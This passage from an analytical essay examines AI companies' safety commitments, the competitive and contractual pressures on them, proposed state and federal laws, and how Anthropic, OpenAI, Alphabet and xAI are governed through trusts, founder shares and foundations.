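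Williams and Freund give another reason. Under the old policy, Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a danger threshold, because it would then have had to adopt very costly safeguards or even pause. A company that can report a high risk and carry on has less reason to hide the risk, but outsiders also have less reason to expect it to act on the report.

Anthropic's earlier promise already allowed exceptions. The 2023 policy let the company loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". The second version, from October 2024, let it lower its safeguards whenever another developer was about to cross one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards that it could weaken if rivals were careless, but since the February change it starts with weaker ones and strengthens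 them if rivals are careful or far behind. Anthropic kept all the safeguards already in place but dropped its unilateral promise to protect future models against theft by governments.

Williams and Freund had never thought a pause likely, and they decided that honesty about the constraints was better than a promise Anthropic wouldn't keep. But they also thought Anthropic had let people believe the old promise was binding. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely consider the change a broken commitment. These outsiders have a good case, because few people who relied on the promise would have read the footnote that contained the exception.

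The new policy soon faced a test. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on November 10, 2026, Anthropic told investors it had met its threshold for AI that doubles the pace of AI progress. Anthropic based this on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, and did not think its newest released model had reached the threshold. Five days earlier, AP (2026) had reported an independent group's finding that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year before.

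The previous policy set a lower threshold for automated research, and reaching it would have obliged Anthropic to explain how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. The February text recommends that the whole industry provide such an explanation, while Anthropic itself promised security research, comprehensive monitoring of its AI development, tests of its models' behaviour and reports with outside review. Anthropic had revised the policy three more times by May 26, which makes it harder for outsiders to know what the company has committed to at a given time.

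OpenAI made a similar change before Anthropic did. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, it said it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, to announce the adjustment publicly, and to keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. These conditions narrow the exception, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them.

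These exceptions can reinforce one another. One careless laboratory could give OpenAI grounds to lower its safeguards, and could also release Anthropic from its promise to match careful competitors, which applies only if all competitors are careful. Williams and Freund counted 11 other companies that had adopted safety frameworks since Anthropic published the first. They worried that some would use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks without adding the new reports that Anthropic did.

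### Which promises companies kept

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on the commitments they had made. The average score was 53%, and the highest was OpenAI's 83%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, with an average of 17% and 11 companies at zero. The scores rely on public information, so a company that protects its weights but has disclosed nothing could score zero. But weight security is also expensive and customers can hardly see it, so competition should weaken this kind of commitment most.

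When an audit scores a company by comparing its conduct with its promises, the company can improve its score by promising less. The Future of Life Institute's 2026 index partly avoids this problem by recording reversals, such as the one that followed Google's decision to drop its pledge against weapons work. Anthropic has promised that a third party will review, about once a year, whether it followed its own main procedures. The reviewer will not judge whether the resulting decisions were safe.

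### What restraint has cost so far

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model. The removal cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81% (Constantin, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, 2026). Moonshot planned to publish the model's weights (AsiaOne, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, 2026). A company that runs its model on its own computers can watch for misuse and block it. Once anyone can download the weights, the developer loses that control, so it has to limit what the model learns.

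The model's score on the test fell from 90.5% to 81%, but the previous Kimi model had scored only 33%, so Moonshot still released a much better hacking tool than its last one. Moonshot probably lost little business, because most customers want a model that writes software, and it said that Kimi still rivalled the best US models at coding. This is evidence that a company can give up an ability its customers rarely use without losing much business. A pause loses a company much more business because it delays every ability at once.

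Anthropic has begun to accept disadvantages of that kind too. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company moved the initial training of its next model from November to January. Anthropic says that no security incident caused the delay, and that it will wait longer if it is not satisfied with its progress by then. It has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, and is moving more than 100 additional technical staff to safety and security work. If Anthropic were three months ahead of its nearest rival, a six-week delay would use up almost half of its lead. The day before Amodei announced the delay, Google DeepMind had attributed a leap in its Gemini models to self-improvement.

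Another of Anthropic's steps gives a rough measure of how much competition weakens restraint. After training a model that advances the frontier, the company will now wait 14 days before using it for research on better models. Amodei wants a law that would require everyone to wait 60 to 90 days, according to a Reuters report cited by Parekh (2026) in *AI*. Anthropic is therefore willing to wait alone for about a sixth to a quarter of the time it would accept if its rivals had to wait too. The comparison is imperfect, since Amodei calls the 14 days an experiment that may grow longer, but few other cases show both what a company will do alone and what it would do under a common rule.

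Investors did not visibly punish the six-week delay. Anthropic's shares were up about 8%, at $98.85, in early trading on the day of the announcement. They had been below the $83 offer price the week before, so a move of that size is not unusual for this stock, and the figure isn't adjusted for movement in the wider market. The rise makes a large immediate penalty unlikely, but it isn't evidence of how investors would react to a six-month delay.

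### Whether customers pay for caution

The best evidence for a premium comes from hiring. Amodei wrote that Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down about the responsible practice that attracted them. After a few candidates mention a practice, he wrote, those companies "almost without fail" become more interested in it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, liked Anthropic's request but suspected that some candidates praise the company's principles because they want the job. If so, rivals would overestimate how much such principles help with recruiting.

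Amodei made a weaker claim about customers, saying that something similar happens with them "sometimes". Business buyers have good reasons to pay for a model that protects their data and makes few mistakes. They have much less reason to pay for a pause, because a pause that prevents a catastrophe protects everyone, including businesses that bought from a less careful company. Each buyer can therefore leave the others to pay for it.

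Anthropic's sales contracts also leave it exposed if customers prefer a rival's model. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that about 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay according to use, many of which can cut back or leave with little or no notice. The company has been offering discounts to customers who commit to a minimum spend over several years. Ordinary software companies do this too, so the discounts are not evidence that buyers place no value on caution. To find out whether buyers pay a premium for caution, a researcher would need to compare prices or sales for two equally capable models from companies with different commitments, but two models rarely stay equally capable for long enough to do this.

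In the two-company example, a company needs a net premium worth 20% of the profit it earns when both keep the commitment. Nothing in the public record suggests that business customers pay that much for a promise about catastrophic risk.

### Contracts that require growth

According to Zinner, Anthropic has agreed to pay roughly $900 billion over many years, nearly all of it for computing power and infrastructure. Published totals range from $750 billion to $900 billion, depending on their date and which leases they include. Kahn reported that Anthropic must pay much of its cloud spending regardless of how much its customers use. At the end of June, its customers had contracted for only about $10.8 billion of services not yet delivered. The company told investors that it must increase its revenue rapidly to meet these spending commitments.

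A short pause would not bankrupt Anthropic. It has about $70.7 billion in payments due in the twelve months after September 2026, slightly more than its annualized revenue of $67 billion in the third quarter. If it stopped releasing better models for a year and its revenue fell by 30%, to $47 billion, it would be about $24 billion short of those payments, before staff and other costs. It could cover that gap from the $117 billion it expected to keep from its share sale.

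Several years of slow growth would be much harder to afford. If the remaining $829 billion or so fell due evenly over ten years, Anthropic would owe about $83 billion a year. If its revenue stayed at $47 billion, the money from the share sale would run out in a little over three years, even with no other expenses. Long before that, its lenders and suppliers would probably ask for terms that favored them more. Anthropic's leaders can therefore delay a model for weeks or months, but the contracts make it very expensive to stay behind for years.

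A pause in training would also leave a lot of computing power without its main use. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research on future models, about four times what it spent on serving customers. It could use some of that capacity for safety research, or to sell more of its existing models if customers still wanted them. In February Anthropic gave up a safety promise that would have limited what it could do, and it has chosen to sign contracts that commit it to growth.

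### The case for common rules

A law can have the same effect as a premium without customers paying for it. In the two-company example, with a premium of 3 and a political penalty of 2, a fine of just over 1 for dropping the commitment is enough to make both companies keep it.

In November Amodei proposed a federal law that would require companies to assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or other outsiders would test the models and audit the companies, and evaluators would work inside the laboratories with access similar to employees'. A 60-to-90-day wait would keep AI from improving itself without pause, and the law would slow progress at the frontier more generally. Amodei wants states to be able to pass stricter rules in most areas, and wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause carelessly even if they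 obey the new law.

By July 28, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies had asked the US government, in the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Many of them probably hold shares in companies whose growth this would slow, which makes the request more credible. However, an employee gives up little by supporting a slowdown that only governments could arrange.

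Anthropic's October prospectus, as Mowshowitz read it, required any slowdown to apply to the whole industry. The delay Anthropic announced in November went a little further. Williams and Freund had argued in March that a company that blames competition for dropping its promises should campaign much harder for laws that bind its competitors. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy, had written that "sufficient regulation isn't looking likely". Amodei's proposals answer part of Williams and Freund's criticism, but Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the proposals have been received coldly outside Anthropic.

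California, New York and Illinois already have laws that bind every large developer. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) describes the first two, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes the third.

| Law | In force from | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers, report critical incidents within 15 days |
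| New York RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours; fines of up to $1 million for a first violation |
| Illinois SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Similar duties, with annual independent audits from 2028 |

These laws make it harder for a company to gain an advantage by hiding its risks, but none of them requires a company to pause. Each company also decides most of what its framework promises, and cautious lawyers will advise keeping legally binding promises modest. Williams and Freund noted that Anthropic had published a separate compliance framework to meet its legal duties, which lets it keep its more ambitious goals in a document that regulators don't enforce. The fines are also small compared with the possible gains. A $1 million fine equals what Anthropic earned in about eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

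### Whether common rules favour the leaders

Many critics object that the largest AI companies would benefit from the rules those companies propose, and David Sacks has called Amodei's plan regulatory capture. Karpf pointed out that Anthropic was reportedly preparing to tell investors about a $30 trillion market while its chief executive asked everyone to slow down. The objection is strongest against audits and paperwork. However, New York's and California's laws both have a $500 million revenue threshold, and Anthropic wrote in its February policy that regulators should try to spare smaller developers.

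Limits on speed can protect the leading company or hold it back. A law capping the computing power that any company may use to train a model would help the company with the best model at the time stay ahead. But a 60 to 90 day wait before a company uses its newest model for research would do most to slow the company whose newest model is best at research. A follower could use that time to catch up, particularly if its own models were too weak for the rule to cover. Anthropic, which expects its models to help build their successors, would give up more under such a rule than most of its competitors. Whether a proposal protects the leaders therefore depends on how much each company would have to give up, which differs among Amodei's five elements.

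Common rules also have to reach foreign companies, or at least keep them from taking the lead. No US law binds Moonshot's research in Beijing. Amodei wants the United States to seek an agreement with China on AI safety while it restricts exports of advanced chips. In Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei argues that the US lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions and that there are other ways to slow China down. In the racing model, chip restrictions lengthen the lead, which lets the leader be safer. If the restrictions fail, a law that binds only US laboratories would put them all in the position of the company that alone keeps its promise, earning 6 while its rival earns 12.

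## Who controls an AI company: trusts, founders' shares and foundations

If customers don't pay for caution and contracts penalize delay, a safety commitment lasts only while someone inside the company is willing and able to accept the loss. At most companies that decision falls to the board of directors, which shareholders elect. Anthropic and OpenAI have both changed who elects the board. Both are also Delaware public benefit corporations, a status that changes what their directors may do with shareholders' money.

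### What public benefit law permits

The directors of an ordinary Delaware company can turn down profitable business, but they must be able to connect the refusal to the shareholders' long-term interests. In 2010, a Delaware court ruled that the founders of Craigslist, a classified-advertising website, had failed to do this when they adopted a plan to stop a minority shareholder, eBay, from increasing its stake. The plan was meant partly to protect the site's culture of public service. The court struck it down because directors of a for-profit company can't justify such a measure by saying that they don't want to maximise its value for shareholders.

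Directors of a public benefit corporation can openly give reasons other than shareholders' returns for their decisions, because the law tells them to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in the charter. Anthropic's stated benefit is to build and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term good of humanity. Its directors could also sell the company to a careful buyer even if a careless one offered more, whereas an ordinary board selling control generally has to seek the best price.

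But the law doesn't specify how much weight directors must give each interest. They meet their duty if a decision is informed, free of personal conflicts, and not so bad that no person of sound judgment would approve it. Suppose a board can win a $500 million contract by removing a use restriction. It could refuse because the restriction protects people, or accept because the money would pay for safety research. A court would very probably uphold either choice.

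Only shareholders can sue over how directors strike this balance, and in a listed company they must together own 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At Anthropic's offer price of $83, $2 million bought about 24,100 shares, so many investors qualify. Customers and the general public cannot sue, even though the company's stated benefit is to humanity. Under a 2020 amendment, a director's own shareholding does not by itself count as a conflict of interest in these decisions.

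The same amendment made it easier to stop being a public benefit corporation. A company once needed the approval of two thirds of its voting shares to drop the status, but now the board and a simple majority are enough, unless the charter requires more. The status therefore does little to restrain people who control the board and the vote.

Delaware also requires the company to report to shareholders every two years on how it has served its public benefit. Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026) is the first of a promised annual series and ends with comments from the company's trust. Anthropic wrote the assessment itself, but publishing it gives critics claims to check.

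### The founder share

Anthropic's seven co-founders each own about 240 million ordinary shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offer price. Together they own only about 10% of the company. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* pointed out that a stake this size would have given them limited say once the public could buy shares.

The founder share gives the founders 50.1% of the general vote but no claim on profits. The Class A shares, which the public can buy, divide the other 49.9%, and issuing more of them doesn't reduce the founders' majority. The general vote elects three of the seven directors, so the founders can fill those three seats without anyone else's support.

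Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that if most of the founders can't agree, the founder share votes in the same proportions as the Class A shares. The founders' majority therefore depends on four of the seven voting together. The founder share disappears once the number of founders in the company that holds it has been below three for 90 days.

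Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic equity. If the share price fell 5% because of a safety commitment, a founder would lose about $1 billion on paper today, but only about $200 million after honouring the pledge. The gifts should make such losses easier to accept, and the founders won't lose control by making them. Dario Amodei votes the shares held by two charities, according to Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*.

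There is little sign that founder control costs investors money, though they may dislike having so little say. Lichtenberg cites figures from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, on technology companies that have gone public since 1980. Those with more than one class of shares beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. Founder control probably didn't cause most of that gap, because founders of the most promising companies can demand extra votes when investors are eager to buy. Still, the figures make it unlikely that investors usually lose much money because of founder control.

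### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects the other four directors through a single Class T share. Its power to elect directors was to grow in stages as time passed and the company raised money, according to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*. The trust has been able to elect four directors since February 2026, and it kept that power after the share sale.

The trust has five seats for trustees, one of which was vacant when Anthropic filed its final prospectus. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, is the chair. The others are Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. None of the four made a career in AI safety research, which fits Mowshowitz's description of the trust as a body for good governance.

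Zinner reports that trustees choose new trustees by majority vote and serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit. They must notify the board's nominating committee before appointing anyone. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Anthropic has put its president, Daniela Amodei, on that committee, using an exemption from the stock exchange's rule that such committees be independent. The notice gives a founder the chance to object before a trustee takes office, but not the power to veto the appointment.

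The founders also helped choose the first trustees. *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes Kevin Frazier, who studies AI law at the University of Texas, calling the reliance on five people "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals." He thought the founders' involvement could help preserve the mission or raise doubts about the trustees' independence. It could do both, since trustees who share the founders' views will defend those views against investors but may not restrain the founders.

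The trustees' main power is to choose and replace directors. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the prospectus denies them any authority over daily management or strategy. If they object to a model's release, they have to persuade the directors or elect new ones, and by then the model may be on sale. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), an article in a Swiss business magazine, overstates this power when it says that the trust can halt company decisions.

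The trust can lose its majority on the board. In early October 2026, before the share sale, one of its four seats was empty. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), lists three directors elected by the trust and three by shareholders at that time. The charter then in force let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break a tie, so he could have won a vote against all three of the trust's directors if the other two directors supported him. Under the new charter, one of the trust's four seats requires additional approval, according to Zinner, so a dispute over that approval could again leave the trust without a majority.

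### Overruling or changing the trust

Anthropic designed the trust so that others could remove it. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the original rules. The trustees could amend the trust together with the stockholders or, until the trust gained the power to elect a majority of the board, with the directors. A supermajority of stockholders could also amend it without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority was to grow as the technology became more powerful and the company gained experience with the trust.

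Critics thought this last rule might make the trust worthless. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that stockholders could overrule the trustees and that Anthropic hadn't published the terms for doing so. If a two-thirds majority were enough, a few large investors might manage it, but a 95% majority would be almost impossible to assemble.

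The trust agreement was still unpublished on October 7, 2026, when loops examined the company's charter. The charter allowed the trust's special stock to become ordinary stock only if the trust and supermajorities of several share classes agreed. Any power to dissolve the trust without its consent therefore had to be in the unpublished agreement.

The share sale gave employees a vote through Class E stock, which Anthropic created for staff other than the founders. The vote covers a limited set of matters, which Popular AI describes as specified protections. Mowshowitz concluded that employees and founders can together overrule the trust. Employees would probably do so through their Class E votes.

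The effect of the power to overrule the trustees depends on whether investors or employees hold it. Investors would most likely use it if the trustees gave up too much profit. Employees know more about the models and may care more about the mission, so they might use it against trustees who had become careless. But many employees also own shares, so a long pause would cost them money. The trustees know that the people who can overrule them have the most to lose from a pause.

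Anthropic has also planned for the founders' departure. KSL reports that once the founder share ends, the board will divide into three groups with three-year terms, so shareholders will not be able to replace all the directors at once. The trust will still elect four of the seven directors. If someone with no loyalty to the mission acquired the trust's share, the charter's public benefit provisions would still bind the directors but leave them wide discretion.

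### Large owners without a vote

After the share sale, Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic and Google owned 13.4%, before extra shares diluted both slightly. Together they own nearly three times as much as the founders. But their Class N stock, which has the same claim on profits as Class A, carries no vote except where the law requires one. Delaware law, for example, gives a class of shareholders a vote on a charter amendment that would harm its rights. If Amazon sells its shares to an unrelated buyer, they generally become Class A shares, which the buyer can vote.

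These companies can also influence Anthropic through the conditions on their funding. Rijo reports that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. Google paid part of its promised financing when it bought shares in November, but Zinner says that $10 billion remained for later. The chipmaker AMD will buy up to another $2.5 billion of stock as Anthropic installs more AMD chips. A pause that slowed revenue or construction could delay such payments without either company voting or complaining. Zinner found no evidence that suppliers have used their contracts to pressure Anthropic.

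### A shareholder revolt over a use restriction

Suppose holders of 70% of the Class A votes want Anthropic to drop its two military exceptions and win back government work, and they propose a resolution at the annual meeting. They have 34.9% of the total vote (70% of 49.9%). If four founders agree to oppose the resolution, the founder share and the remaining Class A votes make up 65.1%, and it fails. The founders would block it even if every Class A shareholder voted in favour.

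If the founders are deadlocked, the founder share copies the Class A vote and the resolution passes with 70%. Even so, the restriction stays, because under Delaware law the board runs the business and a shareholder resolution about a particular contract is usually only advisory. If the founders remained deadlocked, the angry shareholders could then elect three new directors, but the trust's four directors could outvote them.

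Shareholders could also sue, arguing that the directors had given too little weight to profit, but their case would be weak. Anthropic expected a little over $500 million from all its public-sector work in 2026, less than 1% of its annualised revenue in the third quarter, so the directors could easily show that a reasonable person might give up that revenue. Shareholders' most effective response might be to sell, because a lower share price makes Anthropic's future capital more expensive and reduces the wealth of the founders and employees, who do have a say.

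Public shareholders therefore can't force Anthropic to drop the restriction, but its own leaders can choose to. Amodei could agree to new terms in a negotiation with the Pentagon, as he agreed in 2025 to give up most of the company's other restrictions. The board could overrule him or replace him as chief executive, and the trust could replace four of the directors if they failed to act. But the trustees would first have to disagree with him, and they might instead accept that the company could do more good with the government as a customer.

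The trustees might also learn late that Anthropic had removed a restriction from a customer's contract. The charter that loops examined required Anthropic to warn the trust before certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model, but changing a customer's contract is not much like those steps. If the trust elected directors to restore the restriction, the founders and employees could overrule the trust. A shareholder who had bought Anthropic stock because of the restriction could sue, but would probably lose for the same reason as the shareholders who wanted it removed.

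### OpenAI's foundation

OpenAI turned its commercial operations into a public benefit corporation in October 2025. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of the corporation and can appoint and remove all its directors. Microsoft held about 27% after the restructuring but elects no directors. On paper, the foundation has more control over OpenAI's board than either the trust or the founders have over Anthropic's.

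The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can also stop a release directly. Stokel-Walker reports that, under an agreement with California's attorney general, the committee can halt a model even if it meets all of the company's own safety thresholds. Normally, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough to release, after advice from an internal group. Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee, with two members elected by the trust. But Frazier saw nothing in Anthropic's prospectus that explicitly requires management to defer to the board on whether to release a dangerous model.

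Delaware's attorney general also set the condition that OpenAI's directors consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' profits, when deciding safety and security questions. This is much stricter than ordinary public benefit law, which always lets directors consider profit. The condition's effect depends largely on what counts as a safety question. Holding back a model that could help build a biological weapon clearly counts, but a limit on military surveillance could be treated as a civil liberties or sales question.

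Many of the OpenAI foundation's directors also sit on the commercial board, so the people who oversee the company are less separate from it than this division suggests. Ellen Aprill, an expert on nonprofit law at UCLA, told Stokel-Walker that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Delaware gave OpenAI a year to have at least two foundation directors who did not also sit on the commercial board. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, was one such director from the start. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano joined the foundation's board in September 2026, a month before the deadline, and attends the commercial board's meetings without a vote.

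The attorneys general can act for the public if a charity neglects its purpose, a safeguard that Anthropic lacks. The right to enforce Anthropic's trust agreement belongs to the company and to groups of long-standing stockholders, according to a legal description quoted in the Effective Altruism Forum post. However, attorneys general are politicians, and one who wanted a commitment dropped could use the same powers to press for that.

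The conditions may also change. The legal scholar Fried, who has compared the two companies' structures, told Fortune (2026) it "wouldn't surprise me" if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify the conditions to get a better price when it sells shares. In a paper written before Anthropic's own share sale, Fried considered Anthropic's structure the better model and stressed that a supermajority of its investors could end the trust. A critic who wants the mission protected from investors would consider that power a weakness.

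### Alphabet and xAI

Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, an ordinary Delaware company whose founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold most of a class of shares with ten votes each. In early 2025 these shares gave them slightly more than half of all votes, although they owned little more than a tenth of the company. The shares lose their extra votes when sold, so unlike Anthropic's founders, Page and Brin can't give away most of their wealth and keep control. Each has only about a quarter of the votes, so if they disagree, the other shareholders decide.

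If Page and Brin wanted Alphabet to keep a costly use restriction, no group of investors could outvote them. The directors would need a business reason for the restriction, but they could usually find one, such as keeping researchers who would otherwise leave. Alphabet has no trust or foundation that could object if the founders wanted to drop a restriction.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, began in 2023 as a benefit corporation in Nevada and gave up that status by May 2024. In February 2026 it became part of SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, which is incorporated in Texas. Musk had about 42% of SpaceX's equity and 79% of its votes a few years before the merger. The deal valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion, so xAI's owners received about a fifth of the combined company. Even if a fifth of the votes had gone with it, and none of those to Musk, he would have kept about 63%.

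The merger of SpaceX and xAI probably made an expensive safety commitment at xAI less likely. SpaceX has contracts to launch satellites and astronauts for the US government, and a president angry about a use restriction on xAI's Grok models could threaten those contracts too. When Trump threatened Musk's contracts in June 2025, xAI and SpaceX were still separate companies with different investors. Now the same shareholders would bear the losses at both businesses, and Musk can decide for all of them.

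### The four structures compared

| Company | Who elects the board | Who can change the rules | Financial stake of those in control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The trust elects four directors and the founders three | The founders and employees together can overrule the trust | Trustees have none; founders own about 10% together, and many employees own shares |
| OpenAI | The foundation elects all of them | The foundation's board, subject to the conditions set by two attorneys general | The foundation owns 26% |
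| Alphabet | Shareholders, with Page and Brin holding just over half of the votes (early 2025) | The board, with Page and Brin's votes | Page and Brin own a little more than a tenth |
| xAI (in SpaceX) | SpaceX's shareholders, with Musk holding most of the votes | The board, with Musk's votes | Musk owned about 42% of SpaceX before the merger |

Anthropic's trustees are the only people in the table with no money at stake, and people who have money at stake can overrule them. OpenAI's foundation is a harder case because its stake, worth about $130 billion at the time of the restructuring, pays for charity and doesn't enrich its directors. If a long pause cut OpenAI's value by 10%, the foundation would have $13 billion less to spend on curing diseases and its other causes. Its directors could sincerely believe that letting the company carry on served the public.

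## How protective ownership has held up under pressure

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Four days later Altman had his job back, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving, as Stokel-Walker recounts. The board had the legal power to dismiss him, but it could not make the dismissal last against opposition from staff and investors.

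### How OpenAI's board lost

The nonprofit had six directors, including Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The other four voted to dismiss Altman and remove Brockman from the board. Microsoft had promised OpenAI about $13 billion but had no seat on the board and heard the news only minutes before the public did.

Microsoft couldn't overrule OpenAI's directors, so it offered jobs to all of OpenAI's staff. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI group there. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the directors resigned and brought Altman back.

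People who resign in protest normally give up their pay and achieve little unless most of their colleagues resign too. Microsoft's offer of jobs removed most of that risk and made it riskier to stay. Employees were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, about three times its value at the start of the year. The buyers were unlikely to pay that much for a company that had lost Altman and many of its researchers. Microsoft also had a licence to OpenAI's technology and supplied the computers OpenAI used, so the staff could have resumed much of their work there.

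The directors could have held out and let the company collapse. According to the employees' letter, the directors had told OpenAI's managers that this "would be consistent with the mission". But the researchers would then have continued their work at Microsoft, where the nonprofit had no authority, so even a director who wanted slower development had little to gain from a collapse.

The board won some concessions. Adam D'Angelo, one of the four, kept his seat. Altman and Brockman did not immediately get theirs back, and Altman accepted an outside investigation. He rejoined the board in March 2024, after the investigators attributed his dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than safety concerns. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, so the dispute was partly about whether the board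 could oversee safety.

The crisis is therefore an imperfect test of whether a board can enforce a safety commitment. The directors also told staff almost nothing about their reasons. A board that held back one dangerous model and showed employees the evidence might keep many more of them on its side. But it would face the same threat if most staff disagreed and a rich competitor offered them jobs.

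### Owners who let a promise go

Larry Page and Sergey Brin controlled Alphabet's votes both when Google promised not to build AI for weapons and when it dropped that promise. Google made the pledge in June 2018, after about 4,000 employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, and also ruled out surveillance that violated international norms. That October it withdrew from bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion over ten years, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit its principles. Even at its maximum value, the contract would have averaged $1 billion a year, less than 1% of Alphabet's revenue at the time.

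In February 2025 Google deleted its list of forbidden AI uses. Senior executives Demis Hassabis and James Manyika cited global competition over AI and argued that democracies should lead its development. There is no public sign that investors pushed for the change, and Google's two founders could have blocked it.

Google's founders had much the same voting control when the company made the pledge as when it dropped it, so their control can't explain the reversal. By the time Google dropped the pledge, competition was fiercer, and employees probably had less bargaining power after the company cut 12,000 jobs in 2023. If staff pressure produced the pledge, the founders' votes never protected it.

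xAI gave up its status as a benefit corporation even more easily. It did so by May 2024, while Elon Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its own nonprofit mission, and the public learned of the change only in August 2025. xAI announced a $6 billion funding round later in May 2024, so investors may have wanted the change, but no published evidence shows that they asked for it. Musk controlled the company and could have kept the status if he had valued it.

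### Two decisions in one week

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic dropped the pause commitment from its scaling policy. Two days later, Dario Amodei refused to drop the company's two use restrictions for the Pentagon. Anthropic was a public benefit corporation with a Long-Term Benefit Trust on both days, and the founder share came only with the share sale in November. The ownership structure therefore can't explain why the company kept one commitment and dropped the other, although it may have made both decisions easier.

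As far as is publicly known, the trust played a small part in dropping the pause commitment. Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them "in consultation with" the trust. Amodei, the chief executive, and Jared Kaplan, who became Responsible Scaling Officer in 2024, are both co-founders. Under that process, the trustees should have had a chance to comment, but the company didn't need their consent, and no public record shows what they advised. Even less is known about their part in the Pentagon dispute. Amodei negotiated with officials and announced the refusal himself.

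The trust probably couldn't have blocked either decision through the board. *The Trust*, an unsigned web page, reports that directors chosen by the trust first formed a majority on April 14, when Vas Narasimhan, head of the drugmaker Novartis, joined the board. The trust had gained the right to fill a fourth seat in February but had not yet used it. By early October a vacancy had ended its majority.

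The trustees gained some powers over safety in 2026. Williams and Freund report that the February policy requires both the board and the trust to approve a risk report only when Anthropic goes ahead with a model partly because it adds little to the danger that rivals' models already pose. On April 29 Anthropic also let the trust request outside reviews of these reports and approve the reviewers, and promised it regular briefings. Refusing to approve a report is the closest the trustees can come to stopping a particular model. But the board only has to consult them before changing the policy again, so it could remove this power as it removed the pause commitment.

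Anthropic may not have needed special ownership to refuse the Pentagon. Chatham House's *Anthropic’s feud with the Pentagon reveals the limits of AI governance* (2026) points out that limits on use are extremely common in technology contracts, and an ordinary board could have turned down a contract worth up to $200 million. Protection from investors became more valuable once Hegseth threatened the company's business with every military contractor. But no major investor is known to have demanded that Amodei give way, so the dispute did not test that protection much.

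Both decisions fit the founders' stated beliefs that pausing alone would achieve little and that the two military uses were unsafe or wrong. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of the policy and is married to co-founder Daniela Amodei, agreed with them about pausing. Mowshowitz notes that Karnofsky was not at Anthropic when it made the original commitments. The founders' judgment is enough to explain what happened in February. The trustees may have influenced them in private, but nothing in the public record suggests that different trustees would have changed either decision.

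### Whether the trust is too weak

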